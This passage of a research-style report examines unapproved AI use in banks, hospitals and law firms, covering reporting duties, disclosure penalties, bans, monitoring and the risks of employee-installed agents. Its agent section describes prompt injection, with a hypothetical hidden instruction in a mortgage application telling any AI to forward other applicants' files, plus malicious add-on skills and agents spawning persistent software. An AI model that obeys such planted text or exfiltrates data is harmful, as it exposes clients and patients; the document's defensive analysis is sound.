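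The main changes in 2026 came from courts and the bodies that advise them. The Upper Tribunal added its declaration about citations, and in February the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, consulted on AI in court documents. The Council suggested that lawyers who take professional responsibility for a document should not generally have to declare AI use, but it proposed stricter rules for witness statements. Neither measure covers which accounts a firm's staff may use for a client's emails.

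### Who has reason to report a mistake

Health privacy law and lawyers' conduct rules differ in whom they hold responsible. The US Office for Civil Rights (OCR) imposes civil penalties on hospitals and their contractors, not on the doctor who pasted a patient's note into an AI tool, though prosecutors can charge individuals who knowingly disclose patient data illegally. US lawyers' rules mostly bind individual lawyers and their supervisors, and only a few states, such as New York, also apply them to firms. In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) can act against individuals, supervisors and firms. Doctors also have personal duties. Britain's General Medical Council, for example, expects them to be open with patients when care goes wrong.

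| | US hospital employee | US lawyer | Solicitor in England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the regulator can usually penalise | The hospital | The lawyer and a supervisor at fault | The solicitor, the supervisor and the firm |
| Duty to report one's own mistake to the regulator | None under HIPAA; the hospital notifies | Generally none | Yes, if the breach may be serious |
| Duty to tell the patient or client | On the hospital | On the lawyer, if the error is material | On the solicitor |

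A hospital employee who pastes patient information into an AI tool has little direct legal reason to report it. HIPAA requires hospitals to discipline staff who break its privacy rules, so a nurse who reports her own mistake may be penalized. The 60-day deadline for notifying the patient starts when someone other than the person responsible knows about the breach or should have known, so the nurse's silence can keep it from starting. The best argument for reporting is practical, because a hospital that learns of the breach the same day can have the chat deleted and may be able to show that the risk was low, in which case it doesn't have to notify the patient.

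Lawyers have a stronger duty, on paper, to disclose their own mistakes. The ABA's ethics committee concluded in 2018 that a lawyer must tell a current client about a material error, which could include a serious leak. The SRA's code goes further by requiring solicitors to report their own potentially serious breaches. They can meet this duty by telling their firm's compliance officer, provided they understand that the officer will pass the report on. The code also forbids anyone to punish a person for making such a report, although it does not excuse the mistake. These rules probably give a junior solicitor more reason to report a mistake than HIPAA gives a nurse.

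This may not hold in practice, because a solicitor also has more to lose than a nurse. A nurse whose employer pays the fine may keep both job and licence, while a solicitor who reports honestly could end their own career. In *Munir*, Tahir Mohammed avoided a referral by reporting himself, but he still had to face the same regulator. Paralegals and hospital clerks, who do much of the routine work that chatbots are good at, often have no professional licence, so whether they report may depend mostly on how they expect their manager to react.

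No published study appears to compare how often health and legal staff report their own AI mistakes. The number of reports alone would not be enough, because a hospital with few reports might have careful staff or staff who are afraid to report. A fair comparison would need hospitals and law firms that use the same method to log when staff paste sensitive data into AI tools. Researchers could then measure what share of the logged mistakes employees had reported before anyone asked.

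## Why employees bypass approved tools, and which controls have been tested

Employees mostly turn to unapproved AI to get ordinary work done faster. In American Banker's *Rise of 'shadow AI' presents dilemmas for tech leaders*, Gilles Ubaghs, a banking adviser at Datos Insights, says bank staff commonly use it to find documents, draft emails and summarise customer calls. The article also cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study in which 21% of workers who had used generative AI in the past week said it had saved them at least four hours. Ubaghs says of pasting a spreadsheet into such a tool that "you probably get away with it". The employee benefits at once, whereas any harm falls mainly on the client and may never be discovered.

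Some employers offer no approved AI tool, or take a long time to approve one. Fortune (2025), reporting on an MIT study, described staff using personal ChatGPT and Claude accounts rather than waiting for official projects to clear technical and organisational hurdles.

An approved tool can also be less convenient than a free one. *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot* (Rader, Rai and colleagues, 2026) describes a private chatbot that Boston Children's Hospital opened to its staff in late 2023. Staff had to apply for access and explain what they wanted it for. New models arrived several months after their public release, and a monthly limit left some users "stressed" about running out.

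Other employees do not know the rules. In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), 41 of 65 respondents at a software organisation were not aware of any AI policy, and another 18 were unclear on the details. The study did not establish whether a policy existed, so some of the 41 may have had no policy to know about. But ignorance does not explain every case. *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026) cites survey evidence that most people who use unsanctioned tools know the policy. The Butler Snow partner who put ChatGPT's false citations into court filings also admitted that he knew his firm's rule.

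### Fear of being judged

Employees may also hide AI use because they expect others to think less of them for it. In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) ran four experiments with more than 4,400 people to test whether that fear is justified.

In one experiment, 497 people imagined doing a work task with either an AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and colleagues to see them as lazier, more replaceable and less competent, and they were less willing to disclose that they used it. In another, 1,215 people rated descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from a colleague or no help. They judged the AI users lazier, less competent and less diligent, whatever the employee's age, gender or job.

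The other two experiments show that the penalty depends on who is judging and on the task. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes one in which 1,718 people acted as hiring managers, whose pay depended on how well their chosen candidate performed. Managers who did not use AI tended to pick candidates who did not use it, while frequent users preferred candidates who used it daily. In the last experiment, with 1,006 people, the penalty disappeared when the task was digital and clearly suited to AI.

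In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) showed 1,026 engineers identical code and varied only the description of how its author had written it. Reviewers who believed the author had used AI rated that person's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona tested how disclosing AI use affects trust, in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that disclosure lowered students' trust in a professor who used AI for grading by 16%, investors' trust in a firm that used it in advertisements by 18%, and clients' trust in a graphic designer who used it by 20%. Trust fell even when people were told that a human had reviewed the output, and it fell more when someone else exposed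 the AI use than when the user disclosed it.

An employee who expects such reactions may reasonably decide to hide their AI use. If admitting it lowers trust by 18 points and being exposed lowers trust by 30 (an invented figure), hiding it loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 60% (18 ÷ 30).

Managers seem to be poor at detecting AI use. Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues enrolled 130 mid-level managers at a consulting firm in an experiment, and 92 completed it (*GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies*, 2025). 44% of managers suspected ChatGPT in work done without it, according to a press release from HEC Paris, the business school behind the study (*shadow adoption of ChatGPT could benefit employees but not the firms*, 2025).

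When managers did not know that an analyst had used ChatGPT, they rated the quality of the assisted work 0.389 points higher than that of unassisted work on a seven-point scale. When they knew, the advantage was no longer statistically significant, and they thought the analyst had made less effort. American Banker reported that managers preferred the assisted work as long as they did not know how the analyst had produced it, and HEC Paris suggested that hiding AI use might help analysts' careers. But the quality ratings with and without disclosure did not differ significantly. The experiment is therefore better evidence that managers undervalue the effort behind AI-assisted work than that disclosure makes them think the work is worse.

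In an experiment described in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), participants gave up some of their own money to reduce the earnings of peers who had used a language model. Participants were also suspicious of people who said they had worked unaided.

### Whether these results apply in a bank or hospital

Most of these experiments asked people to judge strangers from a short description. Reif told Dolan that the effects could be weaker when the evaluator already knows the person, for instance as a hard worker. The fear could be stronger in a regulated workplace, where people who admit to using an unapproved tool can lose their job as well as others' good opinion. The participants judged people for using AI at all, not for using it without permission, so the results are better evidence of why employees hide their AI use than of why they choose unapproved tools.

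In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people rated invented advertisements for family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. The paper cites earlier work in which doctors also judged colleagues who disclosed AI use as less competent. A hospital doctor might therefore worry that both patients and peers would think less of them for disclosing AI use.

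The hiring experiment by Reif and colleagues suggests that the penalty may shrink as more managers use AI themselves. But Schilke and Reimann found a loss of trust even among people who used AI often. In an article for the University of Arizona, they say it is unclear whether the penalty will fade.

For *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), Almog hired 450 freelancers on Upwork to sort blurred images into 16 categories. After each first guess, workers saw an AI system's recommendation and could switch to it. They knew that an HR specialist would score them and that the scores would influence who was invited back at double the pay. For a randomly chosen third of the workers, the specialist saw only their accuracy. For the others, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

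Workers whose AI use was visible switched 26.2% of the time, compared with 30.5% for the rest, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Telling them that the specialist knew about their strong track record made no difference. Their fear of being judged for using AI was well founded. When Almog asked some of them to score each other, they penalised three extra uses of AI slightly more than one wrong answer, even though only accuracy affected their pay.

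People in this experiment used the AI tool less when an evaluator could see them using it, even though the employer had supplied it and wanted accurate answers. Their task was sorting images, which is very different from writing a discharge letter, but bank staff who know that managers read the approved chatbot's logs might be similarly reluctant to use it.

### Bans and blocking

A bank can forbid chatbots in a written policy, block their websites on its network and devices, or do both. A written ban only affects employees who know about it and choose to obey. Blocking affects everyone who uses the bank's equipment, but employees can still use chatbots on their own phones. In a 2024 American Banker survey, 30% of banks restricted generative AI for at least some users.

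*["Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?]* 

A 2025 paper draws on interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, some of whom worked for companies that prohibited generative AI. Three of them used it anyway on personal laptops and kept it off company devices. One participant, who occasionally manages other employees, had "turned a blind eye" to such use. A ban disadvantages these professionals more than most, because AI can speed up tasks that take them longer than they take sighted colleagues. The interviews describe ways around a ban but don't establish how common they are.

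Several technology executives quoted by ISMS.online, a compliance-software company, argue that blocking AI tools makes the problem worse by pushing staff towards personal accounts, but give no data. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found similar arguments in the academic literature.

Canale and Soulis support the view that prohibition fails with a result from Bello and Hastings, whose model leaves risk under prohibition close to the baseline. This result follows from the way they built the model. It places employers on a five-level ladder according to how many of seven kinds of security software they run. The remaining gap, roughly the share of standard AI safeguards that an employer cannot enforce on personal accounts, is:

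gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.9 × share of the seven kinds in use)

"Prohibition" is the bottom level, a written ban with no software behind it, so the share is zero and the gap stays at its baseline of 0.77. Software that blocks AI websites first appears at the third level, where an employer runs three of the seven kinds and the gap falls to about 0.47. The model is therefore not evidence that a ban enforced by blocking fails. Bello and Hastings state that they based the numbers on literature and assumptions, and that the model shows a direction rather than a measured effect. The model also has no term for people who switch to their phones.

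A hypothetical hospital shows why that omission matters. Its staff make 100 risky uploads a month, all from hospital computers. The hospital then blocks chatbots, which stops 60 of the uploads and moves 25 to personal phones. The other 15 still come from hospital computers, perhaps through a site missing from the block list.

| Risky uploads a month | Before blocking | After blocking |
|---|---|---|
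| From hospital computers (recorded) | 100 | 15 |
| From personal phones (not recorded) | 0 | 25 |
| Total | 100 | 40 |

Recorded uploads fall by 85%, but actual uploads fall by 60%. The hospital would overstate its success if it relied on its logs, although blocking would still have prevented most uploads.

An upload from a phone may be worse than one from a hospital computer, because the hospital can't find it afterwards. If each phone upload does *w* times as much harm, the total harm after blocking is 15 + 25*w*, which exceeds the original 100 only if *w* is above 3.4. If blocking had instead stopped 25 uploads and moved 60 to phones, it would have increased total harm once *w* exceeded about 1.4. Whether a ban reduces harm therefore depends heavily on how many people switch to their phones, which the hospital can't measure from its own logs.

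Strict bans have more advantages than the executives quoted by ISMS.online acknowledge. An employee can easily photograph one page with a phone, but getting a file of 600 customers off a managed laptop takes an extra step, such as emailing it to a private address, which the bank can also block. Under a simple ban, a tired nurse doesn't have to decide whether a note still identifies the patient. An employer can also lift a ban later, but may never be able to recall a disclosed record. The privacy regulator in Victoria, Australia, chose blocking for child protection staff after one of them entered a family's details into ChatGPT.

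A ban on AI tools also stops harmless and useful work, and may teach staff to hide any use that continues. Blocking seems easiest to justify when a team handles the most sensitive records, when the employer has not yet assessed any tool, or when the blocked tool is a consumer chatbot and staff already have a good approved one.

### An approved alternative

Offering staff an approved tool should remove the most common reason for using another one, though it only helps if they use it. Robert Skinner, chief executive of the law firm Offit Kurman, said in Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Ramps Up AI Training to Combat Breach Threats, Misuses* (2026) that lawyers without a safe option are "going to find it on their own".

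At Boston Children's Hospital, only 2,149 of about 15,800 employees (13.6%) requested access to the private chatbot in its first 14 months. A third of those never logged in, and 1,134 people, about 7% of all staff, used it at least once. Rader and colleagues asked people why they had never started using it or had soon stopped. Of the 142 who replied, 51% had not found time to explore the chatbot, 22% could not work out how to use it, and only 6% wanted better answers. Some others already had access to another AI platform.

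The hospital did not measure how many staff used outside tools, so the study can't show whether the chatbot reduced that use. The figures also end in January 2025, and only about a tenth of those surveyed replied. The figures do suggest that getting busy people to start using a model takes more work than choosing a good one.

Habit may matter as much as quality. *Employees use personal AI accounts for work, study finds* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on 1.9 million minutes of AI sessions analysed by Harmonic Security, which sells software for monitoring AI use. Employees used personal accounts for work 64.5% of the time, which appears to mean the share of time in personal accounts spent on work, not the share of all AI work done in those accounts. Employers paid for the plans on which 45.6% of employees' personal AI activity took place. Harmonic Security's *Enterprise AI Provisioned. So Why Is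 the Work in Personal Accounts?* (2026) describes the mix of tasks as nearly identical whichever tool people use. If people simply use whatever is already open, an employer could gain a lot by making the enterprise account open by default and blocking personal logins on work devices.

Canale and Soulis cite a survey by Gillespie and colleagues in which 70% of employees who used AI at work used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer. These add up to 112%, so at least 12% used both.

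Community Bank reportedly offered an approved tool, and an employee still uploaded customer data through a personal account on a personal device. Approved tools therefore don't eliminate unsanctioned use, but we can't tell from one case whether they reduce it. According to Bello and Hastings, the bank then blocked unapproved AI sites and tightened access to data, though only the tighter access might have prevented this leak.

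Large companies have run field experiments that gave only some staff an AI assistant, to measure its effect on their work. A bank could do the same and also compare how often the two groups put client data into personal AI accounts.

### Data loss prevention and browser warnings

Employers can set data loss prevention (DLP) software to block a paste or only to warn about it. Zions Bank uses both approved tools and blocking. Its technology chief told American Banker that the bank's controls prevent staff from pasting sensitive information into outside AI tools, even on personal devices, but she gave no results. Paste controls can't stop someone photographing a screen, and DLP misses sensitive text that has no recognisable pattern.

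The largest reported effect of any control comes from a vendor, CultureAI. *How a Digital Bank Reduced Shadow AI Risk by 80%* describes an unnamed bank that installed CultureAI's monitoring and warning software on corporate devices. If an employee tried to paste source code into an AI tool, for example, a message explained the risk and suggested an alternative. CultureAI reports that shadow AI use fell by 80% within a few weeks as staff moved from personal to approved accounts.

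There was no comparison group, so the warnings may not have caused the fall. The bank was also sorting staff into groups with different rules, and some had licences for Google's Gemini. If the software stopped flagging licensed staff once they were in an "approved" group, part of the fall could reflect a change in what was counted. Staff who switched to their own phones would also have dropped out of the figures. CultureAI describes more than 2,000 warnings in the first month as "course-corrects", but a warning does not prove that the employee acted differently.

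The bank could have learned much more by giving the warnings to half its departments a month before the others. If shadow AI use had fallen during that month by 80% in the warned departments and by 50% in the others, most of the fall would have had some other cause, such as new licences.

Independent evidence on warnings is less encouraging. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser extension that flagged problems in their conversations for two weeks. Nearly all reported greater awareness of AI's potential harms, but this did not necessarily change their behaviour noticeably. The extension mostly flagged faults in the chatbot's answers, such as flattery or invented facts; private information was one of 14 categories. Its warnings appeared only after the chatbot had replied, too late to prevent an upload. Warning users before they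 paste information might work better, though people tend to ignore warnings they see too often.

A hospital would also need to see where a warning tool sends the text it checks. The extension that Elangovan and colleagues built sends each exchange for review to an outside language model, which by default comes from a different company than the chatbot. With that default, if an exchange included a patient's record, the extension would disclose the record to a second AI provider.

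### Training and written policies

Training teaches employees which tools they may use, with what data and why. It can help someone who has never heard of the policy, but it won't make a slow approved tool faster.

Few law firms seem to enforce a written AI policy. *AI Adoption Is Outpacing How Firms Manage It* (Heidrick, 2026) reports that only 9% of firms in 8am's survey had a written, actively enforced AI policy, and 54% had no structured AI training. The article is sponsored content, and Heidrick works for 8am. Solo practitioners, who have nobody to enforce a policy on, made up 45% of the respondents. But even if every one of the 9% came from a larger practice, they would make up only about 16% of the respondents who had colleagues (9 ÷ 55).

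Larger firms offer more training in generative AI. About 70% of the firms that answered Bloomberg Law's questions on technology training offered it to lawyers, and at those firms an average of 73% of lawyers had completed it. The firms reported these figures themselves, and the survey did not measure whether trained lawyers used fewer unapproved tools. Duane Morris combines approved tools with monitoring and blocks some public tools, so a fall in unapproved use there would not show which measure had worked.

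Encouraging employees to practise with AI can also lead them to use unapproved tools at work. Eversheds Sutherland urged employees to spend at least two hours a week of their own time getting to know "their favorite AI tools". The firm also provided training, and nothing suggests that anyone used client data. Still, people who learn on a personal account at home may well prefer it at work.

### Logging

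A hospital can use the logs of an enterprise AI account to find out what a nurse pasted, delete it and decide whether it must notify the patient. The logs may also deter carelessness, but they don't cover personal accounts.

Almog's experiment suggests that employers should be careful about who reads the logs. Workers used the AI recommendations about 14% less when an evaluator could see their use. The task gave them no private chatbot to turn to, but a banker has one. An employer could let only security and compliance staff read the logs and promise not to use them in appraisals, although Almog did not test whether that would help.

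### Fast approval and no-blame reporting

A quick approval process gives employees an alternative to using tools without permission. Canale and Soulis cite a study of 27 unapproved IT systems, which employers phased out, replaced or kept under proper management after discovering them. The bank CultureAI describes found that more than 100 employees had opened an unapproved AI productivity app, and was able to assess the app within days instead of weeks. Neither example shows that faster approval reduces shadow AI. Hospitals are also limited in how quickly they can approve a tool, because they may first need a business associate agreement and a safety assessment.

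No-blame reporting is meant to reveal mistakes while the employer can still limit the damage. Bello and Hastings put a culture of reporting and learning at the top of their ladder, alongside continuous monitoring, but give it no numerical weight because they found no defensible way to measure it. A small clinic doesn't need expensive software to tell staff whom to call if they paste sensitive data into an unapproved AI tool.

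HEC Paris recommends requiring employees to tell their managers when AI helped write a report, and offering incentives that recognise employees' effort. The experiments on trust and competence suggest that, without those incentives, the requirement would penalise the people who obey it. Employees have less to fear from reporting a mistake to a privacy officer who has no part in appraisals. Under HIPAA, a hospital cannot waive discipline altogether, but it can choose a mild penalty for a nurse who reports a mistake the same day.

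## How unapproved AI agents differ from chatbots

A chatbot without connected tools can disclose only what an employee gives it, and its mistakes have no effect until someone acts on them. An AI agent is software that uses a language model to repeatedly choose actions and tools to carry them out on files, programs or online services. A loan officer who sets one up without the bank's approval might let it search email and open customer files for months. The risk depends mainly on what the officer's login gives it access to.

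### How an agent acts

Suppose the officer connects an agent to a work email account and the bank's customer files, and asks it to find which mortgage applicants still owe documents and remind them. The agent's program sends this request to a language model, along with a list of available tools, such as searching email, opening a file and sending a message. The model only produces text and can't use the tools itself, so it replies with a proposed action, perhaps a search of the inbox for messages from applicants. The program runs the search with the officer's login and returns the results to the model. The model might next propose opening the file of an applicant whose payslips are missing, and then sending an email to ask for them. This process repeats until the model reports that the task is finished.

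Canale and Soulis define an agent as software with a connection to a language model, a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and tools that carry out those actions. Both a commercial product and a script of a few dozen lines can meet this definition. Many agents get their tools from MCP servers, which are programs that give agents access to tools or data through the Model Context Protocol, a connection standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. Once a programmer has written an MCP server for a bank's customer database, colleagues can easily connect their own agents to that server.

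The officer may not need to install anything new. Canale and Soulis note that the Claude desktop app has an agent mode, Cowork, and that agents are spreading from programmers to analysts, marketers and managers. A bank that approved the app for drafting letters may not have approved letting it work through a folder of loan applications.

### Access that continues after the request

With a chatbot, a loan officer chooses a document and pastes it in. An agent opens whichever files the model selects and sends their contents back to the model. If the model runs on an outside company's servers, an applicant's income and debts go there without anyone pasting them. The officer may never learn which files the agent read. A task the officer scheduled for every morning also runs during holidays, until someone cancels it or withdraws the agent's access.

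It is much harder to work out what leaked through an unapproved agent than through a chatbot. When a bank officer carelessly pastes customer data into a chatbot, the bank has to reconstruct one or two messages. But if an agent uses a login that can open 3,000 customer files, the bank has to find out which of them it opened, and the best record may be in the officer's personal account with the AI provider. For non-bank mortgage lenders, the Federal Trade Commission presumes that an outsider with access to customer data acquired it. Without a record of what the agent read, a lender would struggle to justify reporting only the files the officer remembers.

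Software that monitors browser pastes will miss much of the data an agent sends, because the agent's program can contact the model directly. Canale and Soulis cite Cisco security researchers who warn that personal agents can become hidden channels for leaks that data loss prevention does not catch.

An agent does not always disclose more than a chatbot. Some agents use a model that runs on the employee's own computer, so the text need not go to an AI company. An agent that can see only an employee's calendar also exposes less than a chatbot into which the employee pastes whole customer files.

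### Actions as well as disclosures

If a chatbot drafts a reminder to the wrong applicant, the officer can notice the mistake before sending the message. An agent can send the message itself. It might confuse two applicants with the same surname and email one person's payslips to the other. An enterprise contract with the AI provider would not prevent that disclosure, because the mistaken recipient is the other applicant, not the provider. The agent might also mark an incomplete application as complete, or delete emails it mistakes for duplicates.

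Many agents can ask for permission before each step, but the interruptions remove much of the convenience. Bitdefender's *Technical Advisory* says users of OpenClaw, a free agent that became popular in early 2026, regularly grant it broad permissions such as access to the whole disk. Bitdefender, which sells software that detects OpenClaw, does not say what proportion of users do this.

Agents also seem to do more than read information. Canale and Soulis cite an analysis of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Tools that change something, such as by editing a file or sending a message, rose from 27% to 65% of use. Most of the tools were for software development, so the shift may be smaller or come later in other settings, such as a loan department.

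### Instructions hidden in documents

The officer's request and the applicants' emails both reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably distinguish which text it should follow. An outsider can exploit this by hiding instructions in a document, an attack called prompt injection. For example, a fraudster could include in a mortgage application an instruction, invisible to the officer, for any AI system to forward other applicants' files to an outside address.

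The same line can fool a chatbot if the officer pastes in the document, but a chatbot with no tools connected can only give a bad answer. An agent can leak files this way if it reads text from outsiders, has access to confidential data and can send messages. The loan officer's agent meets all three conditions, as would many useful agents in hospitals and law firms. Doctors read referral letters from other organisations, and litigators read thousands of documents from the opposing side, which has an obvious interest in seeing the litigators' files.

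Canale and Soulis cite two sets of tests from 2024 in which agents followed injected instructions in a substantial share of cases. Newer models may resist better, but the problem had not gone away by early 2026. American Banker's *OpenClaw AI creates shadow IT risks for banks* quotes OpenClaw's own security documentation: "even with strong system prompts, prompt injection is not solved". Akamai describes a 2025 demonstration by LayerX researchers against Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent. Clicking a malicious link could cause the agent to collect personal information and send it to an outside server. These researchers' tests do not show how often criminals succeed.

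Add-ons give outsiders another way to gain access. OpenClaw users can download "skills", packages that teach the agent new tasks, from a public registry. Bitdefender scanned the registry and found almost 900 malicious skills, nearly 20% of the total. A skill has the same permissions as the agent, so an officer who downloaded a malicious one to help with PDF files could give its author access to everything the agent can open. Snyk, which sells security software to developers, found a less dramatic but more common weakness in the skills it analysed, 28% of which exposed agents to third-party content that nobody controls.

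### Logs that name the employee

The agent uses the officer's login, so the bank's systems record its actions under the officer's name. Canale and Soulis quote the documentation for local MCP servers, which warns that such a server "runs with your user account permissions".

Suppose the bank's log shows that the officer opened 340 customer files between two and three in the morning and emailed 12 of them to an unfamiliar address. The officer may have stolen them. The agent may have misunderstood its task, or followed an instruction hidden in an application. An intruder may have taken over the agent. American Banker describes a flaw in OpenClaw, since fixed, that let an attacker take control of a user's machine after one click on a malicious link. The log entries could look the same in all these cases, but the bank should respond differently to a thief, a careless employee and the victim of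 an attack.

The agent's history of proposals and commands could show whether the officer or the agent decided to copy the files. An employer can require an approved agent to store that history centrally. An unapproved agent's history may exist only on the officer's laptop or in a personal account, where the officer under suspicion can delete it. A dishonest employee could also copy files deliberately and blame an agent.

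Hospitals use access logs to catch staff who look up neighbours or celebrities. A nurse whose agent opened 40 patients' records to prepare a handover might look like a snooper, and the hospital would have trouble proving otherwise. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues say that shadow AI makes incidents hard to reconstruct partly because of such gaps in attribution. Some managers they interviewed said administrators with elevated system permissions were using AI informally. An agent running under an administrator's login might be able to alter other people's accounts as well as read files.

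The officer can still reasonably be held responsible, having chosen to install the agent. Judges in the false-citation cases did not excuse lawyers just because a tool had produced the error. But even if the officer is blamed, the bank still has to find out which customers to notify and whether an attacker still has access.

### Evidence that employees are installing agents

The largest published count covers programmers. Snyk collected telemetry from nearly 10,000 developer environments. According to Canale and Soulis, 50.8% of the developers had at least one MCP server and 43% ran two or more AI coding environments. Snyk also reports that one in 12 had a setup with a security problem rated high or critical.

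These figures cover MCP servers, which agents use and many employers permit, so they do not measure unapproved agents. Snyk found servers outside employers' central inventories, but Canale and Soulis do not report how many. The figures are even less informative about loan officers or nurses, since software development accounted for 90% of MCP server downloads in the analysis of 177,436 tools. They are more relevant to banks' technology departments, where some programmers can access customer databases.

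OpenClaw, an AI agent created by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger and previously called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, provides more direct evidence. It runs on the user's own machine and can handle tasks from sending email to controlling the lights at home. Bitdefender reports that its business customers' employees had used one-line commands to put "hundreds of AI agents" on company machines. It does not say how many machines it monitored or which industries they were in, so readers cannot calculate a rate from this figure.

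Token Security (2026) found in less than a week of analysis that 22% of its customers had employees actively using the agent. A customer counts towards that share even if only one employee uses it. If every customer had 1,000 employees and users were spread among them at random, about one user per 4,000 employees would produce the 22%, because 1 − (1 − 1/4,000)^1,000 is about 0.22. The real rate could be much higher, but it can't be calculated from the published figure.

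Token Security gives the example of an employee who runs the agent on a personal laptop and connects it to the company's Slack. A bank that stops employees from installing software on office computers would still be exposed if employees can open work accounts on their own devices. American Banker reports that the security company Bitsight detected OpenClaw in finance and other sensitive industries, but does not give the number of firms.

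Browser extensions are the closest thing to agents in Akamai's data. At companies with more than 2,500 employees, 9.53% of users had an AI extension, compared with 17.7% at medium-sized companies. About 42% of AI extensions asked for permission to run scripts in web pages, nearly three times the share for extensions in general. That permission can let an extension change a page as well as read it, but it doesn't necessarily make the extension an agent.

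Other evidence suggests that unapproved agents were still uncommon in some workplaces. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed managers at the 27 Australian infrastructure operators between December 2025 and April 2026, while OpenClaw was spreading. Informal chatbot use was widespread at almost all of them, but the researchers found no evidence of agents. Managers may not know what their staff have installed, so this is only weak evidence that there were none.

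### Who has restricted OpenClaw

Some employers and authorities reacted quickly. The Financial News (2026) quotes a representative of the South Korean internet company Kakao confirming that the company had restricted OpenClaw on its internal network and work devices. Two other South Korean companies, Naver and Danggeun, reportedly did the same.

In March 2026, Bloomberg reported that Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices. According to the extract in Slashdot's *China Moves To Curb OpenClaw AI Use At Banks, State Agencies*, some employees at state-run banks were not allowed to install it on office computers, or on personal phones that used the company's network. Other notices only required approval before installation. Several organisations told staff who had already installed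 it to tell their superiors, which suggests these organisations thought some staff had done so.

Bloomberg's report relied on anonymous sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (Parashuraman, 2026). Public warnings from Chinese authorities make it more believable. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that a vulnerability database run by China's industry ministry published security guidelines, and that the central bank separately warned about AI in finance. Several Chinese cities, however, were offering subsidies to companies that built products on OpenClaw.

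Two later stories about American banks cover restrictions on AI agents, but not on agents that employees use without approval. *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes limits on agents that try to enter customer accounts. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) concerns agents that the banks deployed themselves.

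Neither American Banker nor Bitdefender identifies a bank, hospital or law firm where an unapproved agent harmed a customer, patient or client. Both wrote in the first weeks of OpenClaw's popularity, when few such cases could have come to light. Some cases may also be missed because an employer that sees only the employee's name in a log may attribute an agent's leak to the employee.

The closest documented case is the Ontario hospital breach, in which a former doctor's notetaking software recorded a meeting he did not attend. The software had continuing access and acted without a new request, as an agent can. But it may have been following a setting to join meetings on the calendar, without a model determining its next step. The breach shows what continuing access can lead to, but it is not clear evidence of harm from an agent.

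### How agents could multiply unapproved software

An agent can also create software that outlasts the original task. The loan officer's agent might write a script that copies new applications into a spreadsheet every night. The script could keep running after the officer has forgotten it or left the bank. Some of this software may itself be an agent, such as a program that uses a model to decide how to handle each new application. Such an agent could create more software without a person requesting it.

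Canale and Soulis argue that this could make shadow IT grow much faster. Employees used to adopt tools that somebody else had built, but an agent can build a small one for them at almost no cost. As evidence that organisations see building as a real alternative to buying, they cite a McKinsey survey in which almost one in three respondents said their employer had decided not to buy a piece of software because AI coding agents could build the same thing in-house.

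Their model tracks the number of unapproved "artifacts", which include scripts, automations and MCP servers:

X(t+1) = (1 − d + s × f) × X(t) + r × A(t)

Here X(t) is the number of artifacts in month t, and A(t) is the number of employees using unapproved agents, each of whom creates r artifacts a month. A share d of the artifacts disappear each month, because the employer removes them or people stop using them. A share f of the artifacts are agents, and each agent creates s more artifacts a month on its own.

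Suppose a bank has 100 unapproved artifacts, 20 of which are agents that each create one new artifact every two months. Then f is 0.2, s is 0.5, and the agents add 10 artifacts a month. If only five disappear each month (d = 0.05), the total grows even if no employee creates another. If 15 disappear (d = 0.15), the total can't grow without limit, however many employees the bank has. In general, growth is exponential when s × f is greater than d.

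Canale and Soulis illustrate the model with r = 0.5 and s × f = 0.10, and with agents spreading gradually through the workforce. The table uses a simpler case in which every employee uses an unapproved agent from the start and there are no artifacts at first.

| Time | Artifacts per employee if 5% disappear each month | Artifacts per employee if 15% disappear each month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 | 5 |
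| 2 years | 22 | 7 |
| 3 years | 48 | 8 |
| 5 years | 177 | 10 |

When d is 0.05, the total is multiplied by 1.05 each month (1 − 0.05 + 0.10), plus whatever employees add. Their additions matter less as the total grows, so growth approaches 5% a month, which doubles the total about every 14 months (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.05). When d is 0.15, the multiplier is 0.95, and the total settles at 10 artifacts per employee (0.5 ÷ 0.05), where the monthly loss of 5% equals the 0.5 that each employee adds.

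Ten artifacts per employee is still ten times the level that Canale and Soulis calculate for shadow IT before agents. Most of the alarm about exponential growth depends on agents creating further artifacts by themselves, but this tenfold rise does not. If agents created none (s × f = 0) and 5% of artifacts disappeared each month, the multiplier would again be 0.95 and the total would again settle at 10 per employee. Employees would only have to create tools ten times as often as they did before agents, which is much more plausible than agents creating them by themselves.

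Canale and Soulis acknowledge their model's weaknesses. Its values are illustrative, and they do not claim that any organisation has crossed the threshold. They know of no measurement of s. The statistics they cite show agents taking more actions, but not that the resulting artifacts create others. The model also leaves out limits such as employees' attention, computing budgets and the number of tasks worth automating. Without these limits, it reaches 177 artifacts per employee after five years, but people would probably abandon most of them long before then, which would raise d.

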